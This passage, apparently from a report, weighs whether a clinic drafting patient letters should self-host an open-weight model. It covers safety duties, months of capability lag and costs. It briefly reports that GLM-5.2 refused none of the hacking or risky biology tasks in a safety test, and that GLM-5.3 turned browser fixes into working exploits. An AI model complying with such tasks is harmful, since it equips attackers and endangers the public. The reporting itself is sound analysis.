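The clinic also takes over the vendor's safety work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a safeguard once people have downloaded the model. It reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in a safety test. A clinic that writes letters has little need for those refusals, but it must now provide its own filters, access logs and protection against planted instructions. Its staff must also keep intruders out. In October,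 the research group Epoch AI reported that a newer model, GLM-5.3, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A small clinic may well be worse at this work than a large vendor.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but they are now only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows between releases. Kimi's was 64 days when its parameters came out on 4 November.

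Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* similarly found that open models lagged the best models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found four to seven months for slightly older models. Few clinics need an assistant that can find security flaws, so the general figures are more relevant to them. Hardware may matter more, because the leading open models need far larger machines than those with a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for such a card take up to a year to match the best.

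Public test scores may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. A clinic's letters are more like the private tests, because developers haven't seen them either.

For routine letters, a model several months behind the leading ones may still be good enough. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive tasks. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, clinicians judged that most of the letters an open-weight model drafted for cancer patients needed low to moderate editing, but more of them were unwilling to recommend the drafts to colleagues than were keen to.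 The researchers also doubted that expert reviewers would catch every critical error, so an organization that moves the model in-house still needs to measure how well its reviewers catch errors.

The clinic can settle this by testing both models on the same letters. If the open model's failure rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, it would produce 50 more harmful letters a year and cost $100,000 more if nobody reviewed them. The clinic can compare that $100,000, plus the cost of hardware and staff, with the $135,000 it might otherwise spend retesting a vendor's model five times a year.
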